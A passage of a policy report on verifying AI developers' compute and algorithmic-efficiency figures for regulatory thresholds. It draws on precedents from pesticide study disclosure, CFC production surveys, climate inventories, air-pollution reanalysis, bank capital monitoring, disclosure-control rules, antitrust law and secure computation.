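In its published defence, the EPA says its evidence was broader and more relevant. It says it used 15 animal cancer studies against IARC's eight, and left out studies of worms, fish, reptiles and plants because they reveal little about cancer in people. Company tests also follow Good Laboratory Practice, rules meant to make laboratory work consistent and reliable. The commentary objects that regulators use these rules to dismiss sound academic work, including newer methods that the rules do not cover.

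Neither percentage is a fair estimate of how often glyphosate damages DNA. Suppose laboratories run 200 comparable tests and 40 are positive, a true rate of 20 per cent. If journals publish all 40 but only 16 of the 160 negative tests, a reader finds 71 per cent positive. If companies submit all 160 negative tests but only two positive ones, a regulator finds 1 per cent. Such selection could produce roughly the counts Benbrook reported even if every laboratory worked honestly. Real differences between the tests could also produce them, and the counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

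Direct evidence of selective submission comes from elsewhere in pesticide regulation. Axel Mie and Christina Rudén identified 35 studies of harm to the developing brain that companies had given to American regulators. In 2023 they reported that the companies had not disclosed nine of these studies to the EU. They could discover this only because the American regulators held a fuller set.

Unpublished evidence is therefore not always biased in the same direction. The FDA's files corrected the bias in the journals because companies had to list their trials in advance and report on all of them. A collection of studies that companies choose to submit lacks that protection and may be less balanced than the published literature.

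### How the EU opened the studies

Two lawsuits forced the EU to reconsider who could read the glyphosate studies. According to Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate*, Anthony Tweedale had asked in 2014 for two toxicity studies used to set the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can safely consume every day. Four Green members of the European Parliament had asked for parts of the cancer studies. There were 12 of these, according to Burchi (2019), *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information*.

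FoodNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019) reports that the parliamentarians wanted the methods and results sections. EFSA had given them raw data in 2016, but tumour counts are hard to interpret without knowing how the laboratory ran the experiment. EFSA refused to release the rest, to protect the companies' commercial interests.

On 7 March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled both refusals. De Bandt's *EFSA's decisions refusing access to the toxicity and carcinogenicity studies* sets out the rule the court applied, under which the public interest in disclosure is presumed to outweigh commercial interests if the information relates to emissions into the environment. Spraying glyphosate releases it into the environment, and the court held that the public is entitled to understand both what such releases consist of and how they could affect the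 environment. The European Ombudsman's *Judgments of the General Court* (2019) reproduces the court's press release.

These judgments helped only people who asked for documents about emissions. Legislators adopted Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 that June, and since March 2021 it has required EFSA to publish the studies that support an application without waiting for a request. A company can ask EFSA to keep certain items confidential, such as a manufacturing process, but has to show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests.

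The regulation also deals with selective submission. Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of studies commissioned to support an application before the work starts. EFSA keeps the notifications in a database and compares them with the application. The application is inadmissible if it leaves out a notified study, or includes one that was never notified, without a valid justification. The company may reapply, but faces a six-month delay.

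Laboratories also report studies, so a company would need a laboratory's cooperation to hide one in the EU. Studies from before 2021 and studies for other markets can still go unreported. After EFSA publishes the studies, it asks outsiders whether other relevant evidence exists. In exceptional cases of serious controversy, the Commission can have EFSA order a new study to check the disputed results.

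### What carries over to compute thresholds

Selective publication would bias a review of a compute threshold in both directions. Researchers prefer to publish methods that work, which exaggerates how much a typical new idea improves algorithmic efficiency. But leading developers keep their best methods secret, so the literature may still overstate how much compute a capability now needs. The missing studies in medicine were mostly failures, but those in AI also include many of the greatest successes, so a reviewer cannot assume that the published estimates are too high or too low.

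Developers' submissions could be just as selective, and the direction of the bias would depend on how the threshold works. A company that wants to keep a cap from falling has reason to submit evidence that efficiency is improving slowly. A large company that already complies with the rules might prefer a low threshold that also covers its smaller rivals, and would stress how fast efficiency is improving. A reviewer therefore cannot correct for self-interest by adjusting every submission in the same way.

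The FDA's approach suggests asking for a list of all relevant training runs, including the disappointing ones. Such a list may be more useful than a detailed account of a few runs that the developer picked. Reviewers should also compare what a developer tells different authorities, as Mie and Rudén did.

Data without methods would put reviewers in the same position as the four parliamentarians. A developer could report that a new training method needs a fifth of the compute of an old one, but a reviewer could make little use of that figure without knowing which benchmark the developer used and how carefully it tuned the old method. Pesticide companies could disclose their methods without revealing much, because laboratories use standard procedures that rivals already know, but an AI developer's training methods are often the very information it wants to keep secret.

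Publication is also less dangerous to a pesticide company than to an AI developer. For a number of years, EU law stops competitors from relying on the company's studies to get their own products approved, even if the studies are public. A rival AI developer that reads about a better training method can start using it the same day. The presumption about emissions would not help anyone seeking an AI developer's training records either. Publishing everything by default largely solved the access problem for pesticides, but it would be much harder to justify for AI training methods.

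Registration would also be difficult because AI experiments are less standardized than drug trials or toxicology tests. Researchers running a drug trial fix the protocol, primary outcome and sample size in advance. Toxicologists follow published test guidelines that specify how many animals to use and for how long. AI developers have no register of training experiments and no agreed way to measure efficiency. They run many small experiments, change course when early results disappoint, and may change settings halfway through a training run. Without a primary outcome set in advance, a reviewer cannot tell whether a developer has switched outcomes.

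A register limited to large comparisons of old and new methods could still work. Before each comparison, a developer would tell the review body the models, the benchmark and the amount of compute, and it would then report the result whatever it was. The EU already requires notice of models that will pass 10^25 FLOP, so there is a precedent for telling an authority about a training run in advance. Small experiments would stay outside the register, and developers might move sensitive work into them.

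Slowness is another obstacle, as it is with the IPCC's timetable. The Cochrane review based on Roche's full reports appeared more than four years after Roche promised them. Tamiflu had not changed in that time, but a review of AI training methods that took as long would describe methods that developers had already abandoned.

Full access would not settle the largest disagreements about efficiency either. Suppose efficiency truly triples each year and selective reporting exaggerates the gain by 32 per cent on a logarithmic scale, the same percentage by which it exaggerated the effect of the older antidepressants. Reviewers would then estimate a 4.3-fold yearly gain. After two years they would set a threshold about half as high as it should be, a small error compared with the 400-fold gap between the thresholds that the published estimates imply. Much of that gap comes from choices of method,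 and experts could still disagree about those after reading the same records, as they did over Tamiflu and glyphosate.

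## How have other international and scientific bodies used data they could not publish?

When publishing data would do too much harm, a review body can have a trusted intermediary examine it instead. This independent party receives the confidential data, checks or combines it, and releases only agreed results. Chemical makers, governments, health researchers and banks have used such arrangements, with mixed success.

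### Chemical makers and their accountants

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In the 1970s scientists began to suspect that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. To estimate the damage, they needed production figures for each gas, but producers did not want rivals to learn their output.

The producers' trade body therefore had an accounting firm, Alexander Grant & Company, collect the figures. Each producer sent a completed questionnaire directly to the accountants, who published only totals. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to the end of most CFC production. In the months that followed, 15 producers set up the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS), which later took over the series.

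In the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982), the accountants named the 20 companies that had reported but gave no company's output. (FC-11 is another name for CFC-11.) For each gas, they published aggregate figures for yearly production since 1931, sales by hemisphere, and recent sales by use. A total hides a company's figure only if enough companies contribute to it, and statisticians have numerical rules for judging whether it does.

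The breakdown by use helped scientists estimate emissions from the totals. Gas in a spray can escapes almost at once, while gas in a refrigerator or rigid foam can stay there for decades, so equal production can lead to very different emissions. For the 1980 edition, Du Pont, itself a producer, calculated emissions from production using a method already published in a journal. Since the totals were also public, anyone could repeat the calculation.

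The accountants were open about their main weakness. They wrote that they "made no attempt to independently verify" what companies told them. They did ask each company to estimate its own probable error, e, and combined the answers as

total error = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

For CFC-11 this came to about 1.2 per cent of all production since 1931. The formula assumes that the companies' errors are unrelated and partly cancel out. If 19 companies each err by one unit, the formula gives a total error of 4.4 units, but the true error is 19 units if they all understate their output. The formula therefore does not account for a shared motive to report too little.

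Producers outside the survey caused a larger problem. In 1981 the reporting companies made about 93 per cent of the estimated world output of CFC-11 and 78 per cent of CFC-12. Published figures for the Soviet Union showed growth of 18 per cent a year from 1968 to 1975, and the accountants assumed that this rate had continued. They also assumed that Eastern Europe made 15 per cent as much as the Soviet Union and that China made none.

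A year earlier, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981) had instead used the average of the reporting companies' guesses about these countries. The new method cut the estimate of the countries' CFC-11 output up to 1980 from 484 million pounds to 253 million, and raised the CFC-12 estimate from 789 million to 1,164 million. Readers could notice the change and argue about it because the accountants had described both methods.

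Scientists still use the AFEAS series. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* uses it for production before 1989 and UN data from then on. Its model allows actual production to be well above the reported figures but no more than 5 per cent below them, and allows an error in one year to carry over into the next. This is a reasonable way to use self-reported totals, and a review body could treat developers' compute figures similarly.

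### What the atmosphere revealed about CFC-11

According to official reports, the world had stopped making CFCs for spray cans, foam and similar uses by 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues found from atmospheric measurements that CFC-11 emissions had nevertheless risen. They estimated the unexpected emissions at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. EFCTC, which represents European fluorocarbon makers, cited this figure with concern.

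Scientists can estimate emissions without any help from producers. If B is the amount of a gas in the atmosphere and τ is its average lifetime in years, yearly emissions E are

E = (change in B over the year) + B/τ

CFC-11 lasts about 50 years, so natural processes, mainly sunlight high in the atmosphere, destroy about 2 per cent of it each year. Without new emissions, the amount would fall at that rate. Between 2014 and 2018 it fell by only about 0.5 per cent a year, so new emissions must have replaced about 1.5 per cent a year. An error in the estimated lifetime would shift the emissions estimates for every year in the same direction, so scientists can be more confident that emissions rose than about their exact level.

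Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so rising emissions alone did not prove that anyone was making it. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* combined past production with estimates of leakage and found that the two could broadly explain emissions through 2012, but not afterwards. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* recounts that other researchers traced about 60 per cent of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They also found increased emissions there of two chemicals involved in making CFC-11, which suggested that the factories were in the same region.

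Investigators in China found supporting evidence. Caixin Global (2019) reported that factory staff had told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that CFC-11 was cheaper and more efficient than the legal alternatives, and that workers hid the materials. The group estimated China's emissions at 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year, somewhat more than the roughly 8,000 tonnes that atmospheric scientists' figures imply for eastern China. China disputed the evidence. Atmospheric CFC-11 began to fall much faster from late 2018, soon after the findings became public.

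The questionnaires could not have revealed this production, because nobody had reported it. The measurements were convincing partly because two separate networks of stations got consistent results without needing the producers' cooperation. But there were too few stations to locate the source of the remaining 40 per cent.

A discrepancy also does not force anyone to act. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* describes a similar gap for HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant. Megumi Seki, of the Montreal Protocol's secretariat, said that the amounts countries report as destroyed are "taken at the face value" and that no cases of non-compliance were under investigation.

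Even when reports are accurate, some emissions go uncounted because the definitions exclude them. The accountants' totals left out CFCs that factories used up in making other chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline* (Bourguet and Lickley, 2024) estimates that making a single refrigerant this way accounts for 90 per cent of emissions of one CFC and 65 per cent of emissions of another. A count of training compute could likewise be accurate by its own rules and miss much of the relevant compute if it left out discarded reinforcement-learning attempts or the compute used to write synthetic data.

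### Climate inventories and the locked cabinet

Under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), governments submit inventories of their greenhouse-gas emissions, and teams of experts review them. Some of these numbers can reveal business secrets. If a country has only one ammonia plant, anyone who knows the plant's emissions and the usual emissions per tonne of ammonia can work out how much ammonia the plant produces.

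According to the UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003), only 13 industrialised countries claimed confidentiality or merged figures to hide individual ones between 2000 and 2002, mostly for industries such as chemicals and metals. Governments still wanted a standard procedure, and later in 2003 they adopted the UNFCCC's *Code of practice for the treatment of confidential information*.

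A government that wants its data protected first sends a signed notice stating which information is confidential and on what legal basis. The convention's secretariat confirms receipt and promises in writing to protect the information. The government then submits the data on paper, separately from the rest of its inventory. Under the UNFCCC procedures that implement the code, staff store the papers in a locked cabinet used only for them. They keep the data out of the emissions database and log every document taken out or returned.

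All reviewers sign an agreement to protect confidential information, which continues to bind them after the review. Before a reviewer sees the data, staff check whether they need it and whether they have a conflict of interest. This usually limits access to the team's leaders and the experts on the industry concerned. They read the data under supervision, may not copy it, and lose access at the end of the review week. Staff do not send the data to experts who review an inventory remotely.

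When a team visits the country instead, the government can show its data under its own rules. The team has to resolve any questions before it leaves, because it will not see the data again. It may not put confidential information in its report, and any internal notes that contain it stay confidential.

The secretariat had proposed that the report at least mention that the team had considered confidential data and give any relevant conclusions. The adopted code does not require this, although it would have been little work for governments. As a result, a reader may not be able to tell whether the experts checked a confidential figure or simply accepted it.

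The UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025) updates the code for reviews under the Paris Agreement. Governments can now send data through an encrypted system, even for desk reviews, and the secretariat records the year, country and type of information in a register. A reviewer who breaches the rules loses access immediately. The data do not become public after a fixed period, and if somebody asks for them after 20 years, the secretariat must get the government's consent before releasing them.

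The procedure is much stricter than the IPCC's, which lets anyone with relevant expertise register and ask for an unpublished source. However, it is less effective at obtaining data. The government decides what is confidential, and under the 2025 rules neither staff nor reviewers can overrule it. The code applies when a government voluntarily allows access. The review guidelines under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, required a government to submit the data once it had received an assurance of confidentiality, though only in accordance with its own law.

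Outsiders can compare the public part of an inventory with the IPCC's published guidelines for calculating emissions, but they have to trust the review team about the rest. This is tolerable because the secretariat expected confidential information to be a small part of what teams review. A review of algorithmic efficiency that worked this way would be much harder to defend, because most of the important evidence would be confidential.

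### The air-pollution studies

The Harvard Six Cities Study followed adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 it reported that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. Two years later, a study of about 550,000 people recruited by the American Cancer Society found a difference of 17 per cent between the most and least polluted cities. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on both studies when it proposed limits on fine particles.

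The air pollution limits could have been expensive for industry, and critics demanded the underlying records. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, the researchers refused to release the personal health data of their 8,111 participants, and opponents accused regulators of relying on "secret science". Removing the names would not have been enough to protect their identities, since a date and place of death can identify someone.

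Harvard instead turned to the Health Effects Institute, a research body funded by the EPA and the motor industry. The institute selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and appointed a separate expert panel to oversee the work. The original researchers gave the team access to their data.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* describes two stages. The team first audited a sample of the original records and tried to reproduce the published results, which can catch errors in the data or the arithmetic. It then tested whether the results held under other statistical models, which was necessary to find out whether the original researchers had got their answer by choosing a favourable model.

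The audit found a few mistakes, including a programming error that had cut short the follow-up of some participants. Correcting them made little difference. Krewski's team calculated an increase in death rates of 28 per cent for the Six Cities data, compared with the original 26, and 18 per cent for the Cancer Society data, compared with 17.

The second stage found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education. In the Cancer Society data, deaths were also associated with sulphur dioxide, and including that gas in the model weakened the link with particles. The institute published all of this with its own commentary in July 2000. Readers could therefore dispute the choice of models and the interpretation, though they still could not run their own models on the data.

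This is the best precedent for reviewing estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which also depend heavily on the choice of statistical model. A team with access to developers' training records could recalculate g under several definitions and publish the whole range. The air-pollution team could publish every result as long as it hid participants' identities, but in AI the result itself may be sensitive, because a developer might not want rivals to know how much its methods have improved.

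### The dispute over barring non-public data

The political argument continued after the reanalysis. Between 2014 and 2017 the US House of Representatives passed three bills to stop the EPA from relying on studies whose data were not publicly available, but none passed the Senate. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a milder rule that would give more weight to studies whose data others could use to check the results. A federal court threw the rule out within a month, on procedural grounds. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to publish the data behind influential scientific findings, except where the law prohibits it.

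Supporters of such rules argue that people who have to pay for a regulation should be able to test the evidence for it. They can also point out that in a reanalysis, somebody else chooses the analyst. Opponents reply that the rules would exclude much of the best evidence on human health, because researchers could not have recruited participants without promising them privacy.

Both arguments have some force, but an outright ban goes too far when independent analysts can examine the data. A ban would also give a developer that wanted to block a lower compute threshold a reason not to publish its records, because it could then object that the review body had relied on evidence nobody could see. The panel would then have only public estimates, which differ widely.

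### Bank capital

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international minimum standards for bank capital, which is mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Before it changes a standard, the Committee needs to know how much more capital banks would have to hold. That depends on details of loans and trades that banks do not publish.

Banks fill in a standard workbook twice a year and send it to their national supervisors, who pass the data to the Basel Committee. The Committee publishes the blank workbook and its instructions on its *Basel III monitoring and QIS* (quantitative impact study) page. Outsiders can see which figures the Committee asks for and how banks are supposed to calculate them, but not any individual bank's answers.

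Taking part is voluntary at the international level, though some countries require it. In the European Union, the European Banking Authority's *Decision amending Decision on the monitoring of Basel supervisory standards* (2026) lists mandatory data and leaves other items voluntary because the authority does not need them for its current tasks. A review of compute thresholds could likewise require developers to report total compute and invite them to provide other data.

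The Basel Committee publishes only aggregates of the data it collects from banks. Its *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025* covers 150 banks, 101 of them large and internationally active. The previous edition covered 176, so an average can change simply because different banks took part. The Committee also explains that some banks had corrected their earlier data, and it refers readers to a public note on its methods. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so losing one participant would distort an average far more.

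These surveys have directly influenced the rules. When the Committee let large banks use their own models to measure the risk of loans, it used survey data to estimate whether total capital in the banking system would fall. In 2006, after the last of these surveys, it kept a requirement that banks multiply the results of those models by 1.06. Outsiders knew the number and the reason for it but could not recalculate it. They would be in roughly the same position if a panel set a compute threshold from developers' records.

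The Committee later found that a common form was not enough to make banks' answers comparable. In a study published in 2013, it asked banks to assess the same hypothetical set of loans. At the extremes, differences in their methods could move a 10 per cent capital ratio up or down by two percentage points. A review body could test AI developers in a similar way by describing a hypothetical training run, with restarts, discarded attempts and synthetic data, and asking each developer to calculate its compute. If the answers differed widely, the developers' figures for real runs would not be comparable.

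The system's main strength is that supervisors have the legal power to inspect a bank's books and punish it for false reports. They are not entirely neutral, since a supervisor may prefer rules that suit its own country's banks. Outsiders can partly check the aggregates against the capital ratios that banks publish in their accounts, but those ratios also depend on the banks' models.

### What made the results credible

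| Case | Intermediary | Access to raw records | Published method | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC production | Accountants hired by the industry | None beyond questionnaires | Notes on estimates and errors | Atmospheric measurements |
| Climate inventories | UN staff and experts nominated by governments | What governments agree to show | IPCC guidelines | Atmospheric measurements, for some gases |
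| Air-pollution studies | Team chosen by a body that the EPA and industry fund | Full access to the study data | Full report on models and results | Later studies of other people |
| Bank capital | National supervisors | Legal power to inspect | Workbook, instructions and methods note | Banks' published accounts, in part |

Independence did little good without access to the underlying data. The accountants had no obvious reason to favour one producer over another, but they could not have detected false answers in a questionnaire. Bank supervisors are less neutral but much better able to detect false reporting. The air-pollution team had both independence and access, and its joint funding made the results harder for either side to dismiss.

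A published method matters most when experts disagree about how to interpret the data. Adding up tonnes of gas is simple, so the accountants' short notes were enough. Estimating deaths from pollution involves many debatable choices, and Krewski's team had to show how much each one affected the estimate. Measuring training compute is more like adding up tonnes of gas, while measuring algorithmic efficiency involves debatable choices like those in the pollution study.

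Suitable intermediaries already exist for AI. METR has seen Anthropic's records, but it needs the company's invitation to do so. The European Commission has legal powers closer to those of a bank supervisor, but no body yet has both those powers and METR's experience with the data.

Companies have no agreed common method for reporting training compute or algorithmic efficiency. A workbook for training compute would be fairly easy to write, as long as it specified which jobs count towards a model's total. For algorithmic efficiency, a review body would do better to ask for the underlying results and have an independent team analyse them in several ways, because a single number from each developer would not show the choices made in calculating it.

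### Could chips or electricity serve as the outside check?

Training takes chips and electricity, and suppliers record what they provide without having to ask the developer what it did with the chips. Chip makers know how many chips they have sold, cloud companies know how many they have rented out, and electricity suppliers meter large sites.

The invented run from earlier used 20,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the site drew 28 megawatts and used about 60,000 megawatt-hours. At full speed, the chips could have performed 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. A reported total of 6.2 × 10^25 would therefore be plausible, but a developer that reported 3 × 10^26 must have used other equipment or made a mistake.

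A limit of this kind catches developers who report too much, but regulators worry more about under-reporting. To detect that, a reviewer would need something like the CFC-11 calculation. The developer would list everything its chips did, including experiments and answering users' questions, and the reviewer would compare the electricity that work should have used with the meter reading. The developer would then need to explain any large amount of electricity left over.

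Even a small remainder can matter. A site drawing 1,000 megawatts, with the same chips at 40 per cent utilisation, would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about ten hours and California's 10^26 in about four days. An unexplained one per cent of the site's electricity over a year would be enough for nine training runs at the EU threshold. The CFC-11 emissions stood out because scientists expected emissions to keep falling, but a large AI data centre is busy with legitimate work all year, so unexplained use would stand out less.

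Converting electricity into compute adds further uncertainty. An H100 chip can perform about twice as many operations per second if it uses less precise numbers, and newer chips do more work with the same amount of electricity. Sales records that list the chip model avoid the second problem, but they do not show how heavily buyers used the chips, and smuggled or resold chips may disappear from the records.

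Electricity and chip data are therefore more useful for finding undeclared sites and checking a company's overall capacity than for deciding whether one model crossed a threshold. They would also become less useful under an international cap that falls over time. The single server that could reach the lowest threshold in the earlier comparison would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles, and no electricity supplier would notice that amount.

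Reviewers cannot use either source to test a claim about algorithmic efficiency, because a chip draws about the same power whether the training method is efficient or not. The nearest equivalent to the atmospheric measurements would be a model from outside the group that supplied the data. For example, developers' records might suggest that a certain capability needs at least 10^24 FLOP, and a university might then publish a model that reached it with 10^23. Reviewers would know that the records were incomplete, provided that they could verify the university's compute and confirm that it had not trained its model on the outputs of a larger one. If no such model appeared, they would learn much less, since someone might have found a more efficient method and kept it secret.

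## Can developers' figures be pooled or checked without being revealed?

Publishing only totals protected the 20 chemical makers that reported to the accountants. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, and a total from a handful of firms can reveal one firm's figure. If only two firms contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. With more firms, subtraction gives only an upper limit on any other firm's figure, but if one firm is much larger than the rest, that limit is close to its actual figure.

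### When a total is safe to publish

Statistical offices face this problem whenever a few companies dominate an industry. Many use the p-percent rule, which sdctools' *Magnitude tabular data* recommends. (This is an online chapter of the European *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025).) Under the rule, a total is unsafe if the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest contribution to within p per cent. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the second firm knows that the largest is at most X − x₂. The total is safe if

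X − x₂ − x₁ ≥ (p/100) × x₁

Suppose five developers used 50, 25, 10, 10 and 5 units of compute in a year, for a total of 100, and p is 10. The second-largest developer can subtract its own 25 from the total and learn that the largest used at most 75, which is 50 per cent above the true figure. Because that error is more than 10 per cent, the review body can publish the total.

Now suppose the five used 80, 15, 2, 2 and 1. The total is again 100, but the second developer can subtract its own 15 and work out that the largest used at most 85, about 6 per cent above the true figure. The review body must either withhold the total or ask the largest developer for permission to publish it. If that developer agrees, the body only has to protect the others. The largest developer can work out that the second used at most 20, which is a third above the true 15, so the total would then be safe to publish.

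*Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), guidance from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, gives 5 to 25 as the typical range for p. It also requires a minimum number of contributors, counting companies in the same group as one, and cites a 1947 law that mentions five. With a minimum of five, a pool of five developers would become too small as soon as one left.

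The guidance tells statisticians to keep p secret. If developers know that p is 10, they also know that any published total has passed the test. In the first example, the second developer could divide its limit of 75 by 1.1 and conclude that the largest developer used at most 68. A review body that publishes all its rules therefore protects developers' figures less well.

The basic rule also depends on rivals knowing nothing about the smaller firms, but in AI they often know a good deal, because Epoch AI and others publish estimates. In the first example, the three smallest developers used 25 units between them. If the second developer can estimate that 25 to within 15 per cent, or 3.75 units, it can estimate the largest developer's 50 units to within the same 3.75 units, or 7.5 per cent. The total is then no longer safe to publish. A cloud company that rents chips to several developers could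 make an even closer estimate by subtracting what it knows about each customer.

Comparing two safe totals can also reveal a firm's figure. If the review body publishes a total of 100 for five developers, then adds a sixth and revises the same year's total to 112, anyone can work out that the sixth used 12. The same subtraction reveals a developer's figure if it withdraws and the body removes its data from past years. When the totals cover different years, the difference includes the other firms' growth, but rivals may be able to guess that growth fairly well. The body should therefore apply the p-percent rule to the difference between any two totals, as well as to each total.

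Breakdowns can also reveal confidential figures. If the body publishes the total and the parts for pre-training and post-training, but withholds the part for synthetic data, readers can find the missing part by subtraction. Statisticians prevent this by also withholding figures that would otherwise be safe to publish. According to the Government Analysis Function, protecting one unsafe figure can mean withholding up to three more, which would leave little of a small table.

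Adding up developers' figures doesn't help find the least compute that reaches a dangerous capability, because that minimum is always a single developer's figure, as is the median when there are five developers. Pooling can hide which developer supplied the figure, but the result still reveals the figure itself. A coarse answer may be enough, however. A panel choosing between thresholds of 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP could act on a statement that the minimum is below 10^24, which reveals much less than the exact number.

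### What competition law allows

Competition law limits what rivals may tell each other, because companies that know each other's costs and plans can stop competing without an explicit agreement. Under American health-care guidance from 1996, the authorities would not normally challenge surveys of prices and wages that fell within a "safety zone". To qualify, a survey had to be managed by a third party and use data more than three months old (Paul Weiss, 2023). At least five providers had to report for each statistic, none could account for more than 25 per cent of it, and recipients had to be unable to identify any provider's figures (WilmerHale, *To Share or Not to Share*, 2023). In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the framework to other industries.

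Both invented totals, including the one that passes the p-percent rule, would have failed the 25 per cent condition. Failing it would not have made them illegal, but the developers would have had no assurance. The age condition is easier to meet for finished training runs and impossible to meet for plans.

The safety zone no longer exists. The Department of Justice withdrew the health-care statements on 3 February 2023 and called them "overly permissive" on information sharing, according to American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*. The FTC withdrew them that July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reports that they opened a public inquiry into a replacement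 on 23 February 2026. The Department of Justice's notice gives information and data sharing as an example of a subject that might need guidance. Until new guidelines appear, the old conditions are a sensible model for a cautious survey, but following them doesn't guarantee protection from a legal challenge.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a "narrow" antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, was wary of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows cooperation on safety. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement under which companies may share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI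 Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement does not necessarily cover coordination on capabilities or the pace of development. Data on algorithmic efficiency are closer to those subjects than to cyber threat information, because they show how cheaply a rival can build its next product.

New legislation might not help either. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to create an antitrust exemption. The version from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, covers information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and theft of data by Chinese companies, but does not obviously extend to training compute. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in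 *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether safety cooperation fits within existing law.

Reporting figures for a threshold review carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow AI development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint promise to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output. A developer that reports its compute to a public authority makes no promise to its rivals. The risk arises if developers agree among themselves what to report, or if the authority's publications let them work out each other's figures. Before a pool starts, its organisers could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

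### Secure multi-party computation

Pooling figures normally requires someone trustworthy to receive them. But with secure multi-party computation, several parties can calculate a result from their combined data without showing their own data to anyone else.

For a total, the method is simple. A developer whose figure is 50 picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, say 317 and 891. It then chooses a third, 842, so that the three add up to 2,050. Everyone ignores the thousands, which leaves 50. The developer sends one number to each of three servers, run by different organisations, and the other developers do the same with their own figures. Each server adds up the numbers it has received and publishes the sum. Anyone can then add the three sums, drop the thousands and get the total. (Real systems use a much larger number than 1,000.)

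Each server receives only random numbers, and all three would have to collude to recover a developer's figure. The method also assumes that the servers add correctly, although more elaborate versions can detect a server that does not.

The technique has worked outside the laboratory for years. In 2008 Danish farmers used it to trade sugar-beet contracts without revealing their bids to an auctioneer, and Boston employers later used it to measure the pay gap between men and women without showing anyone their payrolls. Long calculations are much slower than usual because the servers have to exchange messages as they go, so the method is impractical for training a frontier model. Adding five numbers takes almost no computation, so scale does not prevent frontier developers from pooling their compute figures this way, though none has announced doing so.

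The servers could also apply the p-percent rule before releasing the total, without identifying the largest developer. But the method cannot make an unsafe total safe, because readers see the same number an accountant would have given them. It also cannot detect a false entry, such as a developer entering 30 when the true figure is 50.

### Analysis inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer chip that protects programs and data from anyone with access to the machine, including its owner. The reviewer and the developer first agree on a program that both can inspect. The chip loads the program and uses a secret key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies what it is running. The developer checks the attestation, then sends its records encrypted so that only this environment can decrypt them. The program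 then releases only the agreed results.

A review body could use this to apply Ho and colleagues' 2025 analysis to several developers' confidential model families without any developer seeing another's data. An ordinary server can handle a calculation of that size, so most of the work would be agreeing on the program and preparing the records. With few developers, the body would still have to make sure that the published results did not reveal any one developer's data.

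The arrangement depends on the chip's key staying secret. Ansari lists repeated breaches of SGX, an older Intel version of this technology. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract the keys of current Intel and AMD processors using physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack also undermines the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A developer that owns the server has this access, so the review body should keep the machine in a building that the developer does not control.

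Attesting a whole training run is much harder than analysing its records. Nvidia has announced protection across a rack of 72 chips in its Vera Rubin systems, so Ansari's statement in April 2026 that the protection on AI chips did not yet work for jobs using several chips at once now looks too pessimistic. But frontier runs use tens of thousands of chips, and no developer has publicly attested such a run from start to finish.

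### Signed records from chips

If AI chips counted their own operations and signed the count, a reviewer would no longer have to guess how fully a developer used them. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations and power. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for a meter, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and the owner can access them through the chip's built-in software.

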